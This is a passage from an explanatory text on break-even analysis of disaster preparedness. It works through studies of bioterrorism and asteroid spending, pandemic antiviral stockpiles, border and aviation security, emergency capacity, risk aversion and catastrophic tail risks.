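Parson makes the point algebraically. Let E be annual spending, and suppose that a 1% increase in E reduces the probability P by about α%. An extra dollar then reduces the expected loss, PL, by αPL/E dollars. Spending should stop rising when this reduction falls to one dollar, which happens when E/L equals αP. Posner compares E/L with P itself, which gives the right level of spending only if α = 1.

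If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss from bioterrorism is $100 billion a year, or 50 times the spending. If α were 0.1, an extra dollar would prevent $5 of expected loss, and Posner would be right that the government should spend more. If α were 0.01, an extra dollar would prevent only 50 cents.

Posner's measure of spending is also disputable. Reason objects that he counted only research and monitoring aimed directly at biological weapons. Military operations against terrorists, intelligence work and ordinary medical research also reduce the danger. Reason guesses that a full count would imply a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. For a loss of $1 quadrillion, however, those probabilities correspond to spending $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The upper figure is hard to believe, but even the lower one would make the implied probability 50 times Posner's.

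The method is more persuasive when the gap between the implied probability and the estimated risk is too large for these corrections to close. According to Parson, Posner put annual spending on the asteroid threat at about $4 million. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss that Posner valued at $3 quadrillion. The probability of such a strike is about 1 in 250,000 a year. Dividing the spending by the loss gives an implied probability of roughly 1 in 750 million. Even if the spending prevented only a thousandth of the expected loss, the implied probability would rise to 1 in 750,000, still a third of the estimated risk.

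Parson finds the case for doing more about asteroids persuasive, but points out that it does not establish what to do. Telescopes can find a dangerous asteroid, but preventing the loss would also require a way to deflect the asteroid, and nobody was developing one when he wrote.

### How often a pandemic must come

Governments that stockpile antiviral drugs against pandemic influenza have to buy them before anyone knows when the next pandemic will come. The drugs expire, so the rarer pandemics are, the more stock goes to waste. Balicer, Huerta and colleagues (2005) analysed the choice for Israel in *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*. They assumed that pandemics come three times a century, or a 3% chance each year, and that the drug, oseltamivir, would keep for ten years as a powder.

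On the central estimates, a stockpile for treating everyone who fell ill would save the economy $2.44 for every dollar spent, and one for treating only patients at high risk of complications would save $3.68. These ratios are proportional to the probability of a pandemic, so dividing the assumed annual probability of 3% by each ratio gives the break-even probability. Treating everyone would pay for itself if pandemics came more often than about once every 81 years, and treating only high-risk patients would do so if they came more often than about once every 123 years.

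Balicer and colleagues themselves report a threshold of one pandemic every 80 years for high-risk patients. This is a stricter test than changing one input at a time, because it sets every other uncertain input to the least favourable end of its range. Its closeness to the 81 years for treating everyone is a coincidence.

Other uses of the drug would break even only if pandemics were far more frequent. Giving it to the whole population throughout an outbreak to prevent influenza would return only 38 cents on the dollar. It would break even if a pandemic came about every 13 years. That is close to the rate in the longest historical record that Balicer and colleagues cite, which lists at least 31 pandemics in 400 years. They based their central estimate on the twentieth century, which had only three.

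Lee, Phua and colleagues (2006), in *Economics of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Stockpiling for Pandemic Influenza, Singapore*, chose a shorter interval of eight to ten years, based on how often new strains with pandemic potential appear. Because the stockpile has a shelf life of four years, Singapore would buy it 2.25 times on average before using it. The shorter interval favours stockpiling much more than Israel's assumption of one pandemic in 33 years. But a strain with pandemic potential may cause only a mild outbreak or none at all, so an analyst who includes such strains in p should also include their small losses in the average for L.

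In *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic*, Siddiqui and Edmunds (2008) assumed that the next pandemic would reach the United Kingdom in 30 years and that the health service would have to keep replacing its stockpiled antiviral drugs until then. They counted the stockpile as worthwhile if it cost less than £30,000 for each additional year of life in full health. With a wait of 45 years, each additional year would cost about £28,000 in a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, and £3,800 in one as deadly as 1918. The break-even wait is therefore slightly more than 45 years for the milder kind and much longer for the severe kind. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that the drugs prevent deaths, for which Siddiqui and Edmunds had no direct evidence.

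A later British study leaves less room for error. Watson, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, put the cost of the UK stockpile at £560 million and its expected net benefit at £444 million. They estimated a 38.7% chance of a pandemic during the drug's ten-year shelf life. Adding the cost to the net benefit gives an expected benefit before costs of £1,004 million. The break-even probability is therefore 38.7% × 560/1,004, or about 22% over the decade. That is equivalent to 2.4% a year, or one pandemic in about 42 years.

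Watson and colleagues based the 38.7% on the number of decades since 1900 with a pandemic. It is equivalent to 4.8% a year, higher than the usual estimate they cite, 3% to 4%. At 3% a year, the chance over ten years is only 26%. Stockpiling would still be the better choice, but the margin on the probability would shrink from 44% to 18%.

Even with the higher probability, the calculated chance that the stockpile would cost more than it saved was 77%, because there might be no pandemic, the pandemic might be too mild, or the drugs might not work well enough. The case for buying the drugs depends on a small chance of preventing a very large number of deaths.

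Governments now have to decide again whether to stockpile influenza antivirals. Gavish and Huppert (2026) report in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach* that many of the large stockpiles are close to expiry. They modelled how many hospital beds patients would need in pandemics of different severity, generously assuming that everyone with symptoms received the drugs. In a pandemic like those of 1957 and 1968, the drugs could keep demand for beds manageable. In the most severe scenario for the United States, peak demand would still be five to nine times what hospitals could handle.

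They do not calculate a break-even probability, and drugs that reduced hospital admissions by the 30% to 60% they assume could still be worth buying for a severe pandemic. But their results make it harder to rely on a single break-even probability for all pandemics. If overwhelmed hospitals meant that the drugs prevented a smaller share of the harm in the worst pandemics, a stockpile bought mainly for those pandemics would break even only if they came more often than an average recovery share suggests.

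## How much of the loss preparation must recover

The town's barriers must prevent at least 20% of the damage to break even. To find out whether they would, the town has to compare the damage from a flood with the barriers to the damage from the same flood without them, assuming people still do whatever they would have done anyway.

Suppose the $100 million loss assumes that residents without barriers would pile up sandbags. With neither sandbags nor barriers, the flood would cost $120 million. With the barriers, it would cost $60 million. An engineer who compared the barriers with a passive town would report a recovery share of 50%, when the correct figure is 40%. The comparison should also include anything that people stop doing because of the preparation. If residents trusted the barriers and stopped carrying their belongings upstairs, and the flood then cost $70 million, the recovery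 share would be 30%.

### A rule on border documents

In 2007 the US government planned to require American citizens entering the country by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or one of two approved cards. The rule would cost about $360 million a year, including documents, trips people would no longer take and new equipment at the border. Nobody had a reliable estimate of how much terrorism it would prevent, so *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (LaTourrette and Willis, 2007) calculated the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the cost.

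The expected loss came from a model built for insurers, which combines dozens of types of attack with several thousand American targets. The model's standard estimate was 450 deaths and $1.3 billion of property losses a year. The total annual loss was between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion, depending mainly on the value given to each death and injury. To recover $360 million, preparation would have to reduce the loss by 13% at the lower total or 7% at the higher one.

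Halving the expected loss would double the required reduction, to between 14% and 26%. The least favourable case that LaTourrette and Willis considered assumes half the standard risk and counts only medical costs and lost work for the people killed or injured. The expected loss is then $1 billion, and the rule would have to reduce it by 35%. The most favourable case requires a reduction of only 3.5%. Counting indirect economic losses and damage to government buildings, which the insurers' model left out, would lower the required reduction. The cost estimate left out any loss of trade with Canada and Mexico, and counting that would raise it.

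LaTourrette and Willis stress that these percentages are what the rule would need to achieve and don't show that it would achieve them. The 7% requirement applies to all terrorism risk in the United States, including attacks by people who were already in the country. Mueller (2010), in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, notes that the FBI's director testified in January 2007 that homegrown groups were his chief concern. If only a fifth of the risk came from people who would enter by land, the rule would have to remove 35% to 65% of that part to reduce the total by 7% to 13%.

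### Protection that is already in place

A new measure can recover only the losses that existing measures would let through. Stewart and Mueller work this out for hijackings by multiplying the chances of getting past each layer of aviation security. They count eleven layers before boarding, from intelligence work to the checkpoint, and give each a 10% chance of foiling a plot. The chance of getting past all eleven is 0.9¹¹, or 31%. The table follows 1,000 attempted hijackings through the whole system:

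| Layer | Chance of stopping a hijacking | Attempts remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven layers before boarding | 10% each | 314 |
| Passengers | 5% | 298 |
| Flight crew | 10% | 268 |
| Law enforcement officers who happen to be on board | 1% | 266 |
| Hardened cockpit door | 75% | 66 |

These layers stop about 934 of every 1,000 hijacking attempts. Stewart and Mueller then add the air marshals. They assume that a marshal on board will almost always stop a hijacking and that marshals are on 10% of the flights hijackers choose, twice the share of all flights that marshals are thought to cover. The marshals would therefore stop about 7 of the remaining 66 attempts, or 0.66% of the original 1,000. They would also be on board for many of the other 934, but the other layers would have stopped those anyway.

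Rounding this to 1 point, as Stewart and Mueller do, makes the marshals look about 50% more effective than the model implies. At one attempt a year, the marshals would have to stop 2.4% of attempts to break even on their $1.2 billion cost, and they would fall short with either figure. At three attempts a year, they would have to stop 0.8%, and would break even only with the rounded figure.

The multiplication assumes that the layers work independently. Suppose two checkpoints each catch half of all hijackers. If they are independent, a quarter of hijackers get past both. But if the same skilled half can beat either checkpoint, half get past both and the second adds nothing. Stewart and Mueller acknowledge that their layers may interact. Better screening might make the marshals' job easier by keeping guns off the aircraft. But passengers might hesitate to fight back if they believed a marshal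 was on board.

Hijackers who have got past every other layer of security are also likely to be unusually capable. A study by RTCA, an American aviation standards body, found that a trained team could conceivably take over the cockpit within seconds while the door was open, perhaps too fast for a marshal to react. In that case, 0.66 points would be too high.

The marshals would have a larger effect, adding 1.2 percentage points, if each layer before boarding stopped only 5% of plots, because more hijackers would reach the aircraft. An earlier assessment, which the security specialist Schneier quotes in *Cost/Benefit Analysis of Airline Security*, put their effect at 1.67%. Even that is below the 2.4% required if there is one attempt a year.

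All these figures are for hijackings. A hardened cockpit door does little against a bomb in the cabin, so it would recover a much smaller share of the losses from bombings. A measure that protects against several threats should be judged by whether the total losses it avoids exceed its cost. Including bombings does little to strengthen the case for air marshals. In a later study of airline bombings, Stewart and Mueller found that air marshals and behaviour detection officers, who together cost nearly $1.3 billion a year, failed a cost-benefit test that police and dogs passed.

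### The average and the last dollar

The town's package easily breaks even as a whole, but half of the spending may still be wasted. Suppose the first $1 million pays for barriers along the lowest stretch of the river and recovers 35% of the loss, and the second extends them to higher ground and recovers another 5%.

| | Cost | Share of loss recovered | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
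| First $1 million | $1 million | 35% | $3.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Second $1 million | $1 million | 5% | $0.5 million | −$0.5 million |
| Whole package | $2 million | 40% | $4 million | $2 million |

The package has a benefit-cost ratio of 2, but its second half returns only 50 cents on the dollar. To break even, the second $1 million would have to recover another 10 percentage points of the loss, or the chance of a flood would have to be 20% instead of 10%. The town would do best to buy only the first half. If it could adjust its spending in small steps, it should keep spending as long as each extra $100,000 recovered at least one more percentage point, which is worth $100,000 on average.

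This test works only if the parts are useful separately. Half of a flood wall may protect nothing, because the water can flow around the end. If the first $1 million recovered none of the loss and the second recovered 40%, the town would have to judge the wall as a whole.

The value of an extra dollar also depends on which other measures are already in place. In Stewart and Mueller's model, three-quarters of the air marshals, at $900 million a year, would stop about 0.5% of hijackings if there were no secondary cockpit barriers or armed pilots. With the barriers in place and armed pilots on half of all flights, only an eighth as many hijackings would be left for the marshals to stop. The same spending would then add 0.06 percentage points to the share of hijackings stopped.

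### When capacity runs out

Emergency services face this problem when they decide how large a disaster to prepare for. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan (2008) imagines a hospital deciding how many doctors to employ. An extra doctor saves lives only when more patients arrive at once than the existing staff can treat, which happens less often the more doctors there are.

Let k be the yearly cost of being able to save one more patient at a time, v the value of saving a life, and F the number of times a year that the extra capacity would be needed. Expanding the hospital is worthwhile if Fv > k, or

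F > k/v.

Jongejan illustrates this with a cost of €100,000 a year and a value of €1 million per life. F must then be above 0.1, so the hospital should be able to cope with demands that occur at least once a decade. Extra capacity needed only once a century would return, on average, €10,000 a year for every €100,000 spent. Saving nearly all of its patients in an average year would not show whether the hospital needed another doctor. Its recovery share would also fall in the largest disasters. In *How prepared is prepared enough?*, Jongejan, Helsloot and colleagues (2011) therefore suggest defining preparedness by how often the services expect their capacity to fall short.

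Neighbouring regions can share capacity. If demand in four similar regions varies independently, spreading the patients evenly halves the typical fluctuation each region handles. Sharing doesn't help if a heatwave strikes all four at once. Sending help to one region can also cause losses in another. Hein van der Loo, who chairs the umbrella body for the Dutch regional emergency services boards, said that when other regions send fire engines to a dike breach in Groningen, their own fire services cannot always meet the legal response times (DutchNews.nl, 2025). An estimate of what the reinforcements save in Groningen should subtract any extra losses in the regions that sent them.

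Preventing a rare disaster may be a better use of money than preparing to rescue people from it. The Netherlands could keep a fleet of helicopters to lift people from rooftops after a major flood. Jongejan points out that it would pay for them every year but might need them only once in a century or a millennium, and that they would not protect buildings. In 2008 the Dutch cabinet decided against large purchases for mass evacuation and chose measures that would also help in other emergencies.

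### Preparation that can fail

A recovery share is an average, so it can include the chance that preparation fails completely. It should also include any harm that the failure causes. If residents stay at home because they trust a barrier and the barrier breaks, the town may lose more than if it had never been built. Let s be the chance that the barrier works, g the share of the loss it then saves, and h the share it adds if it fails. The recovery share is

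r = sg − (1 − s)h.

If the town's barrier has a 50% chance of preventing 90% of the loss and otherwise makes the loss 10% larger, the expected share of the loss it prevents, r, is 45% − 5%, or 40%. The chance of success could drop to 30% before r fell to the required 20%.

Doctors face the same question when a patient is certainly ill but may not respond to treatment. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Treatment Decisions Without Diagnostic Tests*, give an exercise in which the patient's health is 36 if treatment works, 16 if it fails and 25 without treatment. Success gains 11 points and failure loses 9, so a risk-neutral doctor should treat if the chance of success is above 9/(11 + 9), or 45%. The exercise represents a risk-averse doctor by taking the square root of each score. Success then gains 1 point (6 − 5) and failure loses 1 (5 − 4), so this doctor would require a 50% chance.

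Risk aversion can favor treating a patient or count against it, depending on what is uncertain. Sevim and Felder (2022) explain in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion* that treatment narrows the range of possible outcomes when the diagnosis is uncertain, but widens it when the treatment itself may fail. The same difference could apply to a town facing a possible $100 million loss. A $2 million warning system that always prevented 40% of the damage would reduce the town's worst outcome to a $62 million loss, including the cost of the system. A $2 million barrier with a 40% chance of preventing all the damage, and otherwise none, would raise it to $102 million. Both would prevent 40% of the damage on average, but a town that cared only about its worst outcome would buy the warning system and refuse the barrier.

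Often both the diagnosis and the treatment are uncertain. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2018) find that the possibility of treatment failure raises the probability of illness needed to justify treatment, sometimes substantially. If a treatment always works and helps a sick patient nine times as much as it hurts a healthy one, this threshold is 10%. If it works only 70% of the time, and otherwise harms a sick patient as much as success would have helped, the average benefit to a sick patient falls from 9 times the harm to a healthy one to 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 9, or 3.6 times. The threshold then rises to 1/(1 + 3.6), or 22%. Felder and Mayrhofer suggest that this could explain why researchers have found much higher thresholds in practice than the standard model recommends, since some doctors who seem too reluctant to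 treat may be allowing for failure.

### Attackers who choose another target

A terrorist who finds one target well guarded can attack another, and the losses there cancel some or all of the benefit of guarding the first. Mueller contrasts this with a tornado heading for Kansas, which will not turn towards Oklahoma if Kansans build better shelters.

Suppose guards prevent 40% of the attacks on a shopping mall, but half of the attackers they turn away go elsewhere and do 80% as much damage. The net recovery share is 40% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8), or 24%. The mall's owner would still count the full 40%, so guards may be worthwhile for the owner but not for the public.

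Mueller reports that suicide bombers in Israel have sometimes blown themselves up on the street because shopping malls were well protected. The Israelis believe that fewer people died as a result, which would mean that the guards still prevented part of the loss. Mueller doubts that this holds in general, because people are often more spread out inside a mall than on the pavement outside. He also questions an American programme to protect about 200 important bridges, because a terrorist who wanted to destroy a bridge could choose the 201st, or one of some 590,000 highway overpasses.

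LaTourrette and Willis avoid part of this problem by measuring the border rule against the total risk of terrorism. A rule that only moved attacks from one city to another would leave that total unchanged and show no benefit, although it would look successful if they counted only the attacks prevented at a particular target.

Some evidence suggests that few attackers have switched from aviation to other targets. Mueller and Stewart argue that if airline security were deterring large numbers of attackers, there would be far more attacks elsewhere. But their argument is also a reason to doubt that the security prevents many attacks, since it suggests there are few attackers to deter.

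### Evidence for the recovery share

The best evidence comes from randomised trials, which are common in medicine. Researchers give a drug to only some patients, and the difference in outcomes shows what the drug adds to the care that everyone receives. Nobody can run such a trial with hijackings or major floods, but researchers can test parts of the preparation. In trials that Stewart and Mueller cite, trained attackers tried to rush a cockpit while crew blocked the way. The crew did not perform satisfactorily without extra equipment. This supports the case for a physical barrier, although most real hijackers would probably be less skilled than these attackers.

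Drills can similarly show whether a town's crews can put up flood panels in time. But they may overstate this ability, because crews usually know that a drill is coming. Jongejan notes that the response to a crisis often differs considerably from the plan. *Improving capability assessments for disaster risk management*, a Lund University dissertation, finds that current practice in official reviews seems to encourage compliance and complacency among the people who carry them out.

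Past events include the surprises that a drill leaves out, but rare events may provide too little data to measure a rule's effect. Suppose a country averages ten attacks a year and a new rule reduces the average to nine. If attacks occur at random, it would take about 76 years of records before the rule and another 76 after it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. A 10% reduction could easily justify the border rule, but officials could not detect it in time to decide. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because an attack that someone decided against leaves no record. According to the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough?*, the US Government Accountability Office criticised the Transportation Security Administration for being unable to evaluate how far its layers of security deter attacks.

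Engineering models can estimate the effect of preparation before any disaster happens, but the estimates depend on their inputs. Stewart and Mueller give the airport checkpoint a 10% chance of stopping a hijacker, while other researchers they cite estimate 50% or more. Using 50% would raise the estimated share of hijackers stopped before boarding from 69% to 83% and reduce the air marshals' contribution from 0.66 to 0.37 percentage points.

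Where data and models are both inadequate, LaTourrette and Willis recommend expert judgement. Experts can then focus on whether preparation will reach the break-even value. The town's engineers think the recovery share could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, so officials could ask them what would have to go wrong for the barriers to save less than 20%. If the engineers answer that the crew might need six hours to put up the panels, with only four hours' warning of a flood, the town can time a practice run.

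## How large the loss must be

A flood would have to cost the unprepared town at least $50 million for preparation to break even. The town's advisers expect $100 million, but that is an average. Suppose again that four floods in five cost $50 million and the fifth costs $300 million. Someone who looked only at the typical flood would conclude that preparing just breaks even, but the $300 million floods account for $60 million of the $100 million average.

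This mistake is easy to make when the record is short. If the town has recorded only three floods, there is a 51% chance that all three cost $50 million, in which case the historical average would be half the true average.

Large floods strengthen the case for preparing only if preparation works against them. Suppose the town's barriers stop every $50 million flood, but a $300 million flood pours over them and does as much damage as if they were not there. The barriers then save $50 million in four floods out of five. That averages $40 million of the $100 million average loss, which is the 40% recovery share in the running example. Multiplying the average loss by the share of floods stopped, 80%, would overstate the savings, because the barriers stop only the smaller floods. If the estimated cost of a large flood rose to $600 million, L would rise to $160 million, but the barriers would still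 save only $40 million, so r would fall to 25%.

### The choice of reference event

An analyst who cannot estimate the average loss may choose one event and ask how often it would have to happen for the spending to break even. The choice of event can determine the answer. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, apply this method to the $75 billion a year by which American domestic security spending grew after September 2001. They later compared the same amount with the Boston Marathon bombing. In the 2011 paper, they assume that older security measures and a more vigilant public reduce the risk by 50%, and that the new spending removes another 45% of the original risk.

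Their main reference event is the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square, New York, in 2010. They value a successful attack of that kind at $100 million, which they consider a high estimate. The break-even rate is $75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million), or 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. Larger attacks give very different answers:

| Loss per attack | Example | Break-even rate |
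|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square, if the bomb had exploded | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | | 167 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 (upper limit) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 attacks | About 1 a year |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear attack on a port | 1 in 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years |

Apart from rounding, every row has the same expected loss, $167 billion a year before any security measures. By Mueller and Stewart's own formula, the new spending would have to prevent 45% of the 1,667 smaller attacks, or 750 a year, although they write that it would have to protect against all of them. The older measures and public vigilance would prevent another 833, and about 83 would succeed.

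This result can be checked against the historical record. The United States did not suffer anything like 83 successful attacks of this size a year in the decade after 2001, so attacks like the Times Square bombing cannot justify the spending. This check does not work for nuclear attacks. If terrorists tried once every 30 years and 5% of attempts succeeded, there would be one successful attack every 600 years on average, so a decade without one would provide almost no evidence about whether the threat was that high.

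Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is dangerously likely should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism, rather than tens of billions a year on general protection. Their reply concerns the recovery share, because barriers around office buildings could prevent many car bombings without reducing the chance of a nuclear attack.

No single row gives the true threshold, because terrorist attacks vary in size. If one attack in 10,000 is the $5 trillion bomb and the others cost $100 million each, the average loss is $600 million and the break-even rate falls from 1,667 a year to 278. If one attack in 1,000 is nuclear, the rate falls to 33. Nobody has enough data to tell these two cases apart. Both figures generously assume that the new spending is as effective against nuclear attacks as against car bombs.

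Looking only at the worst case can be just as misleading. Mueller and Stewart cite a Congressional Research Service finding that the Department of Homeland Security often chose which targets to protect by giving each one up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then adding the two scores. A target that nobody would ever attack could score 80 and rank above a likely target that scored 50 plus 20. Multiplying would have given the first target an expected loss of zero.

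The reference event also matters when an analyst infers a probability from a price. In 2009 the median premium for insuring a $303 million property against terrorism was $9,541 a year. Mueller and Stewart infer that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property at less than 1 in 30,000 a year. But dividing the premium by the property's full value assumes that every attack destroys the whole property. If the average attack destroyed a tenth of the property's value, the same premium would imply a probability of about 1 in 3,200 a year.

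### When a dollar matters more after a flood

The town's thresholds also assume that it is risk-neutral. Suppose instead that its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so that equal percentage losses do equal harm. If the town has $200 million, a $100 million flood would destroy half its wealth, which would be as bad as falling from $100 million to $50 million.

As before, the town can buy a $2 million warning system that cuts the damage from every flood by 40%, or a $2 million barrier that stops 40% of floods completely. The two leave it with different amounts of wealth:

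| | Wealth if no flood occurs | Wealth if a flood occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $200 million | $100 million |
| Warning system | $198 million | $138 million |
| Barrier | $198 million | $98 million |

For the warning system, the break-even probability is the value of p that makes the expected utilities equal:

(1 − p) ln 198 + p ln 138 = (1 − p) ln 200 + p ln 100.

Collecting the terms gives p/(1 − p) = ln(200/198) / ln(138/100), or 0.0312. The threshold for p is therefore about 3.0%, compared with 5% for a risk-neutral town.

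The barrier reduces the probability of a flood from p to 0.6p, so its equation is

(1 − 0.6p) ln 198 + 0.6p ln 98 = (1 − p) ln 200 + p ln 100.

Solving for p gives ln(200/198) / [ln 2 − 0.6 ln(198/98)], which is about 3.7%. If the probability of a flood is 10%, the break-even loss also changes, from $50 million for either option to $42 million for the warning system and $45 million for the barrier.

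In 1972, the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished these two ways of preparing. They called reducing the size of a loss "self-insurance" because, like an insurance policy, it takes money from good outcomes and adds it to bad ones. They called reducing the probability of a loss "self-protection". The warning system improves the town's worst outcome, while the barrier makes that outcome less likely but $2 million worse, and losing $2 million does the most harm when the town has just lost half its wealth.

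In 1985 Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed that, in a model with one possible loss, a more risk-averse person always spends more on reducing the size of the loss but may spend less on reducing its probability. Suppose a flood is 80% likely and a barrier would reduce the chance to 60%. A risk-neutral town would pay up to $20 million for the barrier, but the town with logarithmic utility would pay only about $16 million, because it would probably still be flooded and would then have less money left. The same town would pay about $22 million for a warning system that saved $25 million in every flood, although the expected saving is also $20 million.

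The effect of risk aversion also depends on how large the loss is relative to wealth, so it does not justify a fixed discount on every threshold. If the town had $2 billion instead of $200 million, the warning system's break-even probability would be 4.8%, so the risk-neutral rule would be accurate enough for most purposes.

### Whether governments should be risk-neutral

In 1970 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that governments should ignore risk and consider only expected value. Hochrainer and Pflug set out the argument and its weaknesses in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments* (2009).

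A government can divide a loss among all its taxpayers. The premium that one person would pay to avoid a risk, beyond its expected cost, rises roughly with the square of that person's share of the loss. If twice as many people split the loss, each person's premium falls to a quarter and the total falls by half. With enough taxpayers, the total premium almost disappears. Governments also have many unrelated projects, so unexpected gains on some tend to offset unexpected losses on others.

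The argument works well for a large, rich country. The 2002 floods caused about €9.2 billion of direct damage in Germany, or roughly €110 per person, and the government raised more than enough money to pay for it, mainly through taxes. Hurricane Mitch caused much less damage in Honduras, about $2 billion, but that was roughly $320 per person. Taxpayers there could not have absorbed the loss, because more than half the population lived below the poverty line. A small country also has fewer projects to balance against each other, and a single storm can hit most of them at once.

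Hochrainer and Pflug add an objection that does not depend on poverty. Governments choose carefully which roads to build, but disasters destroy them at random. In their example, a disaster damages one of the twelve links in a road network, which then carries much less traffic than the best network the government could have built with a smaller budget. Each dollar of damage therefore does more harm than an extra dollar of investment would do good, and spreading the cost among taxpayers does not remove this difference. An analyst who includes the lost traffic in L, as well as the repair bill, will already have counted much of the extra harm.

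Spreading also helps only with losses that the government shares among taxpayers. Taxpayers can pay to rebuild a house, but they cannot take on part of someone's death. If the government leaves flooded families to pay for their own repairs, the loss stays concentrated on them, however many taxpayers the country has.

The strongest practical argument for risk neutrality is that extra caution about one danger uses up money that could reduce another. Mueller and Stewart suggest that a few percent of the nearly $10 billion a year spent on American airline security could save many lives if it went to seat belts, smoke alarms and tornado shelters instead. A government that gave extra weight to terrorism because an attack would be dramatic could end up with more deaths overall.

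The right threshold for the town depends on who would pay for the flood damage. If the chance of a flood is 4%, the town would want the warning system, but a risk-neutral national treasury would refuse to fund it. Refusing makes sense if the treasury will compensate the town in full, but the town has the better case if residents must bear the loss themselves.

### Losses with no upper limit

Risk aversion has a much larger effect when a disaster could take almost everything. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient, η, where the value of an extra dollar is proportional to wealth raised to the power −η. A risk-neutral person has an η of 0, and someone with logarithmic utility has an η of 1. If η is 2, halving a person's wealth makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to her.

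Suppose a flood would cost the town $199 million of its $200 million, and the warning system would still save 40% of the loss. With logarithmic utility, the break-even probability is 0.23%. If the flood would leave an unprepared town with a single dollar, the break-even probability is 0.055%. With η = 2, these probabilities fall to about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 20 billion. If the flood would leave an unprepared town with nothing, the break-even probability is zero with either utility function, so any chance of a flood would justify the spending.

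Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that extreme losses may be too likely for analysts to ignore such cases. He describes future consumption with a probability distribution whose spread is uncertain. If economists knew the spread, and the distribution were a bell curve, very large falls in consumption would be so improbable that they would add little to the expected loss. But economists have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, and they cannot rule out that it is much wider than their estimate. Allowing for this possibility gives the distribution a "fat tail", which means that the probability of extreme outcomes declines only slowly as they get worse.

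In Weitzman's model, the harm from a worse outcome grows faster than its probability shrinks, so the average harm has no finite value. He calls this result the "dismal theorem". More data make the middle of the distribution more precise, but no finite amount of data removes the fat tail. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up almost everything they have now to guarantee a little extra consumption in the future. A measure that provided this guarantee would have a break-even probability of zero.

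Weitzman does not recommend this. He makes the answer finite by assuming a minimum level of consumption, which he derives from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's collapse. If they valued survival at 100 times a year's consumption, a rough figure for an individual life, the minimum would be about 1% of present consumption when η = 2. At 1,000 times, it would be 0.1%. An analyst would therefore have to include outcomes in which people lose 99% or 99.9% of their consumption, and the result would depend heavily on a value that nobody can measure well. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas behind his approach than to its technical details.

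Nordhaus, another climate economist, replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. One is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Suppose that deflecting an asteroid would cost $10 trillion and that an impact would reduce consumption to zero. The assumption about utility then implies that humanity should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus considers this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The break-even probability would then be small but not zero.

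The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the model, Nordhaus finds that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if η is at least k + 1, where k measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. To estimate k, he examined ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than 50% in 1.1% of his observations. His estimates of k were mostly between about 2.3 and 4.5. If k is 3, the theorem holds only if η is at least 4, which he considers higher than normally observed.

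This evidence is weaker than it looks. At the low end of his estimates, an η of about 3.3 would be enough. Most of the countries in the data could also trade with, borrow from or receive aid from countries that were not in crisis, which would not be possible after a global collapse. Nordhaus acknowledges that climate shocks differ from the wars and commodity slumps behind most of these disasters.

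His more useful objection for break-even analysis is that the theorem contains no policy. If the worst asteroids were impossible to deflect, they would do the same damage whether or not anyone prepared, so they would not affect the choice. Similarly, a $300 million flood did not affect the town's choice because the barriers could not prevent any of the damage. An unbounded loss lowers the threshold to zero only if preparation would improve the worst outcomes.

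Nordhaus also describes a practical test. Suppose a building code protects against earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year, and bans construction within 100 metres of a fault. Regulators could repeat the analysis with earthquakes that have a 0.1% chance, then a 0.01% chance, and so on. If the distance stays close to 100 metres, they can safely ignore the rarest earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the answer depends on how rare an earthquake they include. An analyst could test a break-even probability in the same way, adding rarer and larger losses to see whether it stops changing.

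### Several catastrophes at once

All the thresholds so far treat one danger in isolation. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can give the wrong answer when the losses, or the costs of preventing them, are large relative to the economy.

In their simplest example, society faces two catastrophes that are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. With η = 2, society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent one catastrophe if it were the only one. When it faces both, it would give up 40% to prevent one, because people who are going to be poor anyway have more to gain from avoiding a further loss.

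Now suppose that preventing each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, since society would give up 40% to prevent either catastrophe. But once society has paid to prevent one, it would give up only 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the other, so it should prevent only one. Preventing both would be better than preventing neither, but worse than preventing just one.

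Martin and Pindyck then apply the idea to seven real dangers, using what they call rough numbers. The cost of prevention and the most society would pay are both permanent shares of consumption:

| Catastrophe | Average interval | Average fall in consumption | Cost of prevention | Most society would pay, η = 2 | Most society would pay, η = 4 |
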